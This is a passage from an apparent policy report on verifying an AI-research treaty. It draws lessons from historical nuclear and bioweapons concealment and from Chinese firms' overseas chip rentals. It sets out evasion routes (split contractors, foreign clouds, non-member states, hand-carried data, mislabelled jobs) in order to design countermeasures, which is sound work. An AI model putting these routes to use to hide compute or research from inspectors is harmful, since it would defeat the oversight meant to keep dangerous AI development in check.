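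The draft's designers accept that governments could abuse its powers, but argue that letting a few people control superintelligence would threaten freedom much more. They suggest narrow legal authority, public reporting and control by several countries as safeguards. Their argument depends on the agreement preventing superintelligence. If AI can do most of the research on hidden chips, watching thousands of former researchers will do less to prevent it while reducing their privacy just as much. An agreement could therefore make the powers over individuals expire unless the parties regularly showed that those powers were still useful.

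## Contractors, foreign clouds and states outside the agreement

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having tanks, military aircraft or submarines, and Allied inspectors searched the country for them. Germany moved much of the forbidden work abroad. A party to an AI agreement could do the same by hiring an outside firm, renting chips in another country, or moving a project to a state that hasn't joined.

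### German rearmament abroad

From the mid-1920s the German army ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow. The Soviet Union, which wasn't a party to the Treaty of Versailles, provided the airfield. The school trained about 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers before it closed in 1933. In 1929 the army also opened a tank school, Kama, near Kazan, where German companies tested prototypes they called tractors. Only about 30 German officers took its courses, but some later trained or led Germany's tank troops.

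In 1922, German shipyards set up a submarine design firm in the Netherlands, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw. It sold designs to foreign navies, and German engineers learned from testing the boats. A boat built in Finland became the model for Germany's first new submarines. When Britain agreed in June 1935 that Germany could have submarines again, the German navy commissioned one 11 days later.

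These projects gave Germany trained people and tested designs that it could use as soon as it was ready to rearm openly, but few weapons. Restricted AI research done abroad would produce much the same things, and they are even easier to bring home.

The Soviet leadership knew about the schools, as did some German ministers, officers and company managers. Officers formally left the army before going and traveled as civilians. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed part of the cooperation, and the German government fell two weeks later. But the Allied inspectors left Germany the next month, and the flying school stayed open for more than six years after the exposure. Kama had not yet opened when the story was published. Both schools closed only after Hitler came to power and relations with Moscow broke down.

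The treaty banned the construction and acquisition of submarines "in Germany", so a Dutch office that designed them for Finland was arguably legal. The schools were harder to defend, because another article barred Germany from sending military missions abroad. But the inspectors had no right to visit the Soviet Union, so they couldn't check whether Germany was complying.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's bomb program. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. For Libya, it ordered parts from workshops in countries including Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa, and shipped many of them through Dubai. The Malaysian company said it had thought its parts were for the oil and gas industry.

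Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Libya had joined, but inspections of its declared nuclear material couldn't reveal what a machine shop in Malaysia was making. The network lasted well over a decade. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts on board. Two months later, Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programs.

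A covert AI project could divide its work in a similar way, with one firm preparing data, another writing software and a third running experiments. None would need to know the project's overall purpose. The work would also be harder to intercept, because the firms could send most of it to each other over the internet.

### Chinese companies and chips abroad

Chinese AI companies have used chips abroad on a large scale, and until November 2026 most of this was legal. A data center in Malaysia could buy the chips that the United States wouldn't sell to China and rent them to a company in Shenzhen. An investor quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) said that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". Nvidia defended the arrangement, telling Wccftech that the rules allowed such clouds by design (*NVIDIA’s Blackwell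 B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*). Gardizy reported in *The Information* that Chinese companies could even use chips inside the United States (*China’s Nvidia Loophole*).

Some rentals were illegal even then. According to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the risks of renting computing power in Southeast Asia, a company on a US blacklist needed a license to rent restricted chips. It was also illegal to use a foreign shell company to hide who controlled the customer, or to move the chips into China.

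The same article describes training models abroad and running them at home as a common compromise. Under an AI agreement, logs from the company's own data centers would then contain no training. Inspectors could still notice a new model running on declared chips with no record of its training. They would have much less evidence if the model stayed abroad and the company brought home only the research findings.

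Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's great AI migration", 2026) cites a rough estimate that Chinese companies could remotely use about one million H100-equivalents, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. That is more than the 660,000 that Epoch AI's central estimate says were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee that access to overseas computing was probably one of several reasons Chinese developers had stayed close behind American ones. He also listed smuggling, distillation and more efficient models (Chan, 2026).

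Customers can also carry data abroad by hand. Huxiu describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of data on 60 hard disks in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. Sending the data at 100 megabits per second would have taken 74 days. Inspectors who monitored only the internet connections between the two countries would have missed the transfer.

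A compute lease can involve several governments. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the British company Nscale will give China's Tencent access to 6,000 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. If an inspecting party suspected someone was using those chips for restricted research, Britain could question Nscale and China could question Tencent, but only Indonesia could order a search of the building.

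Like the smuggling record, these mostly commercial leases are an imperfect guide to a covert project. They show how much capacity is available to rent but not how often inspectors would catch someone misusing it.

### How US law treats remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, concluded in an official 2009 opinion that those controls didn't cover cloud computing services, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. This opened a gap in US law that let a company rent computing power from chips it wasn't allowed to import.

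BIS began to take more interest in chip smuggling and rental in 2026. Its enforcement office was compiling one list of countries where smugglers obtained chips for China and another of countries where Chinese companies rented them, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

On November 19, 2026, a new rule closed much of the gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center in any country if the supplier knows the data center will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that already has the chips also needs a license if it later takes on such customers. One that was serving them before the rule has 90 days, until about mid-February 2027,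 to get a license.

A large amount means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Huxiu puts that at about 750 H100s, which is 47 times as many chips as the draft agreement would let anyone own without registering them. That many chips could perform the draft's prohibited 10^24 operations in a little over two weeks, so a research agreement would need a much lower limit.

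It would also need to add up each customer's computing power across providers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to several that are linked and work as one. If a customer rents 500 H100-equivalents from each of four unrelated providers, each provider may be below the limit even though the customer has 2,000 in total. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what social media users see. A similar exemption in a research agreement would give developers another reason to mislabel their work.

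The rule has already affected the market. According to Huxiu, the Chinese developer Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease in Indonesia. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Nvidia told partners in the region about a temporary halt in shipments. But customers can look elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes inquiries about running and training models in Europe. The licensing requirement applies there too, but BIS would still have to find out who the customer was.

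Congress has not yet put these controls into law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Senators have separately proposed tracking chips and letting Congress review sales to China.

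Without a law, a later administration could withdraw the BIS rule. The rule also formally repeals the previous administration's worldwide chip controls, which the government never enforced.

### Hiring someone else to do the research

An outside firm can supply both researchers and machines, whereas a cloud customer still needs its own researchers. The host party might describe the contract as software development or data preparation, and the firm could run the experiments under its own name.

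Military buyers already seek computing from outside suppliers. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reviewed thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the Chinese military. In one from July 2024, a unit asked for 10 million core-hours of supercomputing from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. The document doesn't show whether the unit got the computing time.

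If the contractor works in a member state and uses declared chips, the research is still logged, but under the contractor's name, so inspectors may not connect it with the company that ordered it. Each company's records could look harmless for the same reason that split jobs do. If the contractor works in a state outside the agreement, there may be no log.

Using an outside firm also creates evidence, because someone has to choose it, pay it, tell it what to do and receive the results. Its employees may be less loyal to the host party than government researchers, and some may be citizens of the inspecting party. To limit these risks, a state could create its own foreign firm and staff it with people it trusts, as Germany did in the Netherlands.

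### Remedies and the need for local help

The table lists six remedies and what each would need from the state where the work takes place.

| Remedy | Cooperation needed from that state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that follow ownership and funding | None to adopt them, but usually some to investigate violations | Hidden owners |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Little if the provider depends on chips or business from members | Resellers and false identities |
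| Contractor declarations | None for the customer's half, some for the contractor's | Contracts that nobody declares |
| Payment tracing | Access to local bank and company records | Barter and secret state budgets |
| Chip sales conditional on monitoring | Permission for inspectors to enter | Chips already in the country |
| Incentives to join | Its agreement to join | States that value independence more |

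#### Following owners and money

An agreement could prohibit restricted research by a party's government, companies and citizens wherever they do it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to apply its bans to their citizens abroad. The BIS rule offers a similar model for companies, because it is based on a customer's ultimate parent rather than the address on the lease.

A rule based only on ownership would miss a laboratory that depends on a party's money but belongs to someone else. It would also miss exchanges in which nobody pays, as when the Soviet Union let Germany use its territory partly in return for military training and technology. The rule should also cover research that a party funds, directs or arranges to receive. It would need an exception for minor investors, or a pension fund could break the agreement by owning a few shares in a foreign AI company.

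Parties can write these obligations on their own, but investigating violations can require another state's help. US agents investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with the missing chips, worked with Singapore's police to check its sites and interview a former executive, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed denies illegally sending chips to China. Without Singapore's help, the United States could have cut off the company's supply, but it couldn't have legally searched the sites.

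#### Checking customers and contractors

Cloud providers are well placed to check customers because they know how much computing each one uses. Before renting a customer more than a set number of chips, they could verify who controls it, where its money comes from and what it plans to do. The United States has begun to require such checks. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some chip sales to China only if the buyer screens out unauthorized remote users, and the November rule requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers.

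A cloud provider may not check a customer very carefully if it could lose a large contract. An inspecting party could test the provider by posing as a suspicious customer, and could require it to keep identity records for audits. Resellers would have to identify the final user and pass that information on. A common body would also need to add up each customer's rentals across providers, so competing companies in different countries would have to share data with it.

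The customer and the contractor could each declare any contract for AI research, data or computing, and inspectors would look for contracts that only one of them had reported. The IAEA similarly compares the sender's and receiver's reports of nuclear material shipments. The method fails if neither party reports the contract, so it is most useful against a customer that has misled its contractor. It would also have caught little of the Khan network, whose suppliers often made parts that looked ordinary.

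The reporting threshold would have to be low. At $2 per chip per hour, the computing for a prohibited run of 10^24 operations costs about $560,000, so a rule that covered only contracts above $1 million could miss the whole run.

#### Tracing payments

Banks can help find undeclared contracts. Renting 750 H100s for a year would cost about $13 million, and inspectors could ask why a furniture importer was paying a data center that much. A company with a legitimate AI business could hide the same payment much more easily among its other bills.

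Secret funds can also be exposed for reasons unrelated to the work they pay for. The German navy paid for some of its foreign submarine work from a secret fund that had also invested in a film company, Phoebus. When Phoebus got into financial trouble in 1927, a Berlin newspaper exposed the fund, and the defense minister eventually resigned. Investigators can't count on that kind of luck, and to trace the payments themselves they would need bank records from every country along the route. A state could also avoid banks altogether by trading chips, fuel or technology for the work.

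#### Making chip sales conditional

Members could refuse to sell AI chips to any data center that doesn't accept monitoring. Nuclear exporters adopted a similar policy in 1992, when they agreed to supply most nuclear equipment only to states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. In 2008 they exempted India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A large non-member could press for a similar exemption.

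The policy would be powerful because the chip supply chain is concentrated. An agreement between the United States and China would still need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the other main supplier countries, to take part. China's own chipmakers would have to apply the same terms.

Chips already abroad are harder to control. Under the BIS rule, owners who continue without a license risk future export restrictions. That should deter a cloud company that plans to expand, but it wouldn't deter a government that already has enough chips for one secret project.

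The terms would also have to be fair to both sides. The November rule adds a license requirement for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), these companies must report monthly. China would be very unlikely to accept such an exemption in a treaty, because a covert American project could use an American company's data center in Malaysia as easily as a covert Chinese project could use Nscale's in Indonesia.

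### States that stay out

A state outside the agreement can refuse inspectors, let foreigners do restricted research legally, and claim the research as its own. If 20 researchers leave a Chinese company and join a new institute in a non-member state, inspectors may be unable to tell whether China sent them or they left to escape the restrictions. The German officers who resigned before going to Lipetsk created the same doubt.

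The best way to deal with states outside the agreement is probably to persuade them to join. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members and created a fund to help poorer members comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. An AI agreement could offer members chips, access to approved models and help paying for monitoring equipment. Countries with few AI chips would give up little by joining, but Malaysia might want more in return. According to Huxiu, the computing load of data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 900 megawatts in 2025. Some of that growth came from Chinese customers.

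The UN Security Council could impose basic duties on states that refused to join the agreement. In April 2004, two months after A. Q. Khan confessed on television to supplying nuclear technology to other countries, it required every state to adopt controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. A similar resolution could require every state to identify large cloud customers. The United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so both would have to accept it. The resulting laws would also provide little protection where governments didn't enforce them.

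The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects members to go much further if they believe superintelligence could kill everyone. Members might tell a non-member to accept monitoring or have its AI infrastructure destroyed. One reader objected that this threat wouldn't stop a drug cartel, which could buy up chips that the agreement had made useless and recruit researchers who had lost their jobs. The reply was that existing chips would keep their value, because owners could still legally run today's models on monitored hardware, and that members would try to keep chips and experts away from cartels.

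A threat of force is fairly convincing against a cartel, which would struggle to run a large data center without a government's protection, but much less so against a state with nuclear weapons. Threatening a weaker state could also be dangerous if the evidence was ambiguous, since the suspected data center might contain a British company's equipment and a Chinese customer's lawful work.

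## What states have hidden from arms inspectors

Weimar Germany and the Khan network moved forbidden work abroad, but states have also hidden much of it at home, in one case inside a research center that inspectors visited twice a year. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. None got a bomb while still a member.

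### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and the IAEA regularly inspected its research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the part Iraq had declared consisted mainly of two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building, and covered little more than a quarter of the site.

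In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form used in bombs. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam almost built his bomb*, one enrichment project occupied three large buildings there from 1982 to 1987. Another used calutrons, machines that separate out uranium-235 with huge magnets, which the United States had given up after the 1940s. Iraq hid the program for about a decade. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* traces the secret work to 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor and Iraq turned to undeclared sites.

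After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear program and let inspectors in. Iraq's first declaration denied having any weapons-usable material. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the first inspection team noticed an electricity supply far too big for that purpose. Iraq had stripped out the equipment, so the team couldn't tell what the plant was for. Veterans of the American program that had used calutrons to enrich uranium later studied the team's photographs. Reconnaissance images showed that as soon as the team left, Iraqis dug up large buried discs, which were calutron magnets.

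When inspectors turned up unannounced at a military camp to look for the magnets, guards stopped them at the gate. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

Iraq then declared three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. In September 1991 inspectors followed an intelligence tip to two buildings in Baghdad and seized documents on the design of the bomb. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the parking lot for days, trying to get the papers back. Iraq revealed more after Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run weapons programs, defected in 1995.

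According to the Washington Institute, Iraq also began a crash program after invading Kuwait in 1990 to make one or two bombs from its declared enriched uranium, which the IAEA was inspecting. The Gulf War stopped the program.

### The Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union only had to keep its program out of sight. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the modern program to about 1972, when Soviet leaders decided to use genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, ran much of it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover and another five that were military.

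The cover story fooled even some people inside. The biologist Vladimir Pasechnik had an unlimited budget and permission to recruit 400 scientists for a laboratory that was supposed to develop vaccines and protect crops. He understood its real purpose only after it was running, according to an obituary in The Guardian (2001).

Pasechnik defected in 1989 and described a program ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Another senior scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, followed in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program had existed, about 20 years after it began.

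Even then, much of the program stayed secret. Biopreparat's managers hadn't known how the top decisions were made, and as Zilinskas points out, the defectors could describe only the ostensibly civilian part, not the larger military one. A defector from an AI company might similarly know nothing about a military laboratory using its methods.

### North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't bring its inspection agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Fischer (1997) writes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium.

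Inspectors could check this story because plutonium keeps a physical record of its past. One standard dating method uses plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium in about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel also removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If a sample has *a* atoms of this americium for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the years since separation are

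t = 14.3 × log₂(1 + a)

A ratio of 0.05 means about one year, and a ratio of 0.16 means about three. Samples of different ages can't all have come from a single separation.

By July 1992, two months after inspections began, the IAEA had found that North Korea's plutonium and waste didn't match each other or the declared history of the fuel (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). Its analyses showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but not whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or several kilograms.

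Waste from the earlier work might have settled the question. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures that looked like waste stores. North Korea had disguised both with trees and other camouflage. Inspectors briefly visited one and saw what seemed to be a one-story building, but later information indicated that it also had a floor below ground. When the IAEA asked to go back and take samples, North Korea said the sites were military and objected to the use of another country's intelligence. In February 1993 the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty.

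North Korea also destroyed evidence in May 1994, when it unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the history of the fuel. An agreement with the United States that year froze the known plants but put off any visit to the two suspected sites for at least five years. The IAEA (2002) still couldn't confirm the 1992 declaration a decade later, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught the false declaration almost at once, but other states failed to act on it effectively.

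### Natanz and Fordow in Iran

Iran began secretly building its pilot enrichment plant at Natanz in 2001, according to the Critical Threats Project. An exiled Iranian opposition group made the site public in August 2002, though Western intelligence agencies may already have known about it. IAEA inspectors first saw it in February 2003.

Building the plant in secret wasn't in itself a violation. Under the rules Iran then followed, it didn't have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran agreed to report any new plant as soon as it decided to build one, but in 2007 it stopped applying that rule.

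On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant publicly. Iran News Now's *IAEA sees risk Iran hiding more nuclear activity* (2009) reports that, according to Western diplomats, Iran declared the plant only after learning that Western spy services had found it.

Inspectors visited in October and found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, though none were installed yet. The layout matched design details that several governments had already given the agency. Iran said it had started construction in the second half of 2007 and wanted a backup in case an enemy bombed Natanz.

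Commercial satellite images showed work at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009). But the Institute for Science and International Security (2009) cautioned that the first tunnels might be older than the enrichment project, since Iran had many tunnels on its military bases. Iran had probably hidden the project for two or three years. Satellite images can show digging without showing its purpose, and inspectors would have the same difficulty with a half-built data center.

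Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, a day before the war of June 2025 began, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that by November 2026 inspectors still hadn't visited the plant and didn't know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. The declaration was of little use to them because they couldn't check it. Iran has also kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in that war (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

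### South Korea's laser experiments

Of the five cases, South Korea's is the most like hidden AI research, because a few scientists ran small experiments in an existing laboratory. The main source is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

Between 1993 and 2000, about 14 scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) ran at least ten experiments related to enriching uranium with lasers. The last ones, in 2000, produced 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to an average of about 10%. The scientists worked within a larger project that used the same technique to separate harmless materials. According to South Korea, only KAERI's president had authorized the experiments, and the government didn't find out until June 2004. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that KAERI thought it could conceal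 such a small amount.

The IAEA had asked to visit the laser center in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In February 2004 a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, gave inspectors wider access and required South Korea to declare more of its research. South Korea let inspectors into the center that March but wouldn't let them take samples, and it still denied that the laser work had involved nuclear material. In August it admitted the experiments in its first declaration under the protocol.

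Inspectors had already found traces of an older secret experiment. In 1982, scientists at a reactor in Seoul separated a tiny amount of plutonium, under 40 milligrams by South Korea's estimate. An official inventory dated May 31 of that year listed the fuel as still inside the reactor, although the scientists had already dissolved it. The next year, South Korea reported it to the IAEA as discarded fuel that had never been used. Both records were false entries about a declared item at an inspected site, much like a mislabeled job in a log.

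In 1997 the IAEA found two suspicious particles in samples from the site. The sampling method was fairly new, so the agency treated the result with caution. It asked South Korea for an explanation in 1999, but South Korea didn't admit to separating any plutonium. More samples confirmed the finding in 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment in March 2004, 22 years after it took place. Officials said that no operating records remained by then.

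The IAEA's board shared its director's serious concern but didn't refer the case to the Security Council. Inspectors had found no sign that the experiments had continued, and the quantities were tiny. The enriched uranium contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, over a million times as much.

### Iraq in 2003

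Governments missed Iraq's secret nuclear program before 1991, then wrongly believed in 2003 that it had an active one. Inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 with many questions unanswered. The Washington Institute described intelligence that Iraq was hiding the parts for three nuclear weapons, complete except for the uranium cores. This intelligence included the names of the officers responsible and the types of truck they used. Newswise's *How close is Iraq to getting the bomb* (2002) reported experts' concerns about the unanswered questions and Iraq's ability to restart its program.

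In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The nuclear judgment was based partly on a purchase of aluminum tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for rockets. IAEA inspectors returned that November, carried out more than 200 inspections and found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

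Search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons. They concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and that the tubes were for rockets. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, the main source for claims about mobile germ laboratories, had made up his story.

Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable at first, because it had lied before and repeatedly obstructed inspectors. It had also destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and without keeping adequate records, so it couldn't prove they were gone. The mistake was to treat a lack of evidence mainly as a sign of good concealment.

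A fruitless search should lower suspicion by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose inspectors start with a probability P that a program exists, and each search would miss it with probability m. After k independent searches that find nothing, the probability is

P × m^k / (P × m^k + 1 − P)

If analysts start out 90% confident that a hidden program exists, and each search has an even chance of finding a real one, five failed searches lower the probability to 22%. But if they assume that the host party can hide anything, the probability stays at 90% however many searches fail.

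The Soviet Union had been similarly suspicious of the United States. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and reporters watched the weapons being destroyed. Soviet officials toured a former weapons site in 1972, and the head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet secret police kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American program continued.

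The same error could occur under an AI agreement. If a company deletes an old model or scraps 5,000 chips without witnesses, its rivals may reasonably suspect that it has hidden them. The company should therefore delete models and scrap chips in front of inspectors, for its own protection as well as its rivals'.

### What exposed the hidden work

| Hidden work | Approximate time hidden | What exposed it | Contribution of checks at declared sites |
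|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi enrichment | 10 years | Military defeat, intelligence, surprise visits and seized documents | None before the war |
| Soviet biological weapons | 17 years until the first defector | Defectors | No inspections took place |
| North Korean plutonium | 2 years or more | Samples that didn't match the declaration | Decisive |
| Natanz | 1 to 2 years | Exiles, and possibly foreign intelligence | None known |
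| Fordow | 2 to 3 years | Foreign intelligence | None known |
| South Korean enrichment | 4 to 11 years | South Korea's own declaration | Small |
| South Korean plutonium | 15 years until the first trace | Samples from a reactor site | Decisive |

Checks at declared sites detected secret work twice, both times because the work was done at a known site and left traces. They didn't reveal the secret buildings in Iraq or Iran. Baker finds the same pattern in Libya and Syria, which also built secret facilities that the older inspection system missed. He concludes that the IAEA needs tips from national intelligence agencies.

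Inspecting declared sites was still useful. In about 50 years, according to Baker, no state tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the treaty's standard safeguards, though Iraq's crash program would have been an exception if it had got that far. States that wanted a bomb mostly built separate facilities, which took extra years and exposed them to spies and satellites. Attested logging would probably have a similar effect, deterring violations on declared chips and pushing determined cheaters toward hidden ones.

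The record of detection may look better than it is, because nobody can count the programs that remain secret. Baker thinks there are probably few of these, since a state usually wants its enemies to know that it has nuclear weapons, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a covert project that used its model to speed up research or break into computers might gain more by staying secret.

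### How the Additional Protocol widened access

Negotiators wrote the standard nuclear inspection agreement around 1970 to check declared material. They assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them, and that most states couldn't build a complete set of nuclear facilities alone. They also thought states wouldn't accept wide searches by inspectors. Iraq showed that the first two assumptions were dangerous.

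The IAEA first made more use of powers it already had, such as swabbing surfaces at declared sites and asking for designs earlier. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements. The protocol widened access in three main ways.

- States have to declare more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories, closed facilities, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and all the buildings on a nuclear site.
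- Inspectors can visit these places on 24 hours' notice to resolve questions.
- They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. If the state can't provide access, it has to try to satisfy them in another way, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Under these rules, Iraq would have had to declare the other buildings at Tuwaitha. The wider declarations also make it easier to act on a tip. If inspectors learn of a centrifuge factory that a state didn't report, the omission is itself a violation, whereas without the reporting requirement the factory would only be a reason for concern.

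South Korea's case suggests another benefit of requiring declarations, which is that a government must ask its laboratories what they are doing before it can declare their research. If South Korea's account is true, its government had no plan to cheat and learned of its own institute's violation only shortly before it had to submit the new declaration. An AI agreement could likewise make each government survey its laboratories and developers, which might uncover work that the government didn't know about.

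Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret plant for making bomb material while the protocol applied to it. The protocol also helped inspectors find particles of processed uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran. But the record is short, and states choose whether to join. Iran wasn't applying the protocol when it built Fordow, and though it later resumed, it has since stopped again. Even with access, inspectors can't settle every question quickly. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear work in 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force.

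### How well the comparison fits AI

Baker is cautiously optimistic that states could verify some AI agreements, because they overcame similar political obstacles in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Inspectors could count warheads under soft covers without seeing the designs. Baker estimates that inspecting large AI data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. He recommends starting with a limited system that is easy to expand, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

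Baker's argument covers only AI training that uses large numbers of specialized chips. He assumes that engineers will develop secure and affordable ways to check those chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and that ordinary chips won't offer a way around the rules. He acknowledges that algorithms and data are harder to track. His optimism therefore applies fairly well to a limit on training runs that need 10,000 chips, but not to a ban on research that a team can do with 16 chips.

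Inspectors may have a greater advantage in finding large clusters than the nuclear comparison suggests. Iraq and South Korea both extracted uranium from phosphate, the raw material of fertilizer. A covert AI project has no such common source of advanced chips, because so few companies can make them. A large cluster also needs a lot of power, and the electricity supply at Tarmiya was one of the first clues to what Iraq had been doing there.

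Small-scale AI research leaves behind nothing like the plutonium particles found in Seoul. A chip that has run a forbidden experiment is not measurably different from one that has rendered a film, and overwriting a disk can destroy the results. Attested logging is meant to create the missing evidence, so that inspectors can look for contradictions in the host party's account as they did in North Korea. But it produces hashes only for chips that have a network tap, whereas plutonium leaves traces even in an undeclared laboratory.

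Scaling up is also easier in AI. The South Korean scientists would have needed over a million times as much uranium-235 to reach the IAEA's benchmark for a bomb, which would have taken an industrial plant. The draft agreement's prohibited training run is only 25,000 times as large as the original experiments on the transformer. Better algorithms could keep shrinking that ratio, whereas the uranium benchmark stays the same.

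Finding a hidden data center late would also do more damage than finding a nuclear site late. Nuclear inspectors often had years to catch up, because a bomb program has to build plants and then slowly produce material. Intelligence agencies found Fordow before it held any centrifuges. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, once running, could complete the prohibited training run in a little over a day. When inspectors found Iraq's equipment, they crushed the centrifuges, cut up the magnets and had the enriched uranium flown out of the country. Inspectors could similarly destroy a hidden data center, but they couldn't be sure of finding every copy of the model it had trained, and its researchers would still know any better training method they had found.

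The IAEA at least knew which South Korean laboratory had the lasers, but 16 H100s could run in an office that inspectors would have no reason to visit.

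## Whistleblowers, citizens and intelligence agencies as detectors

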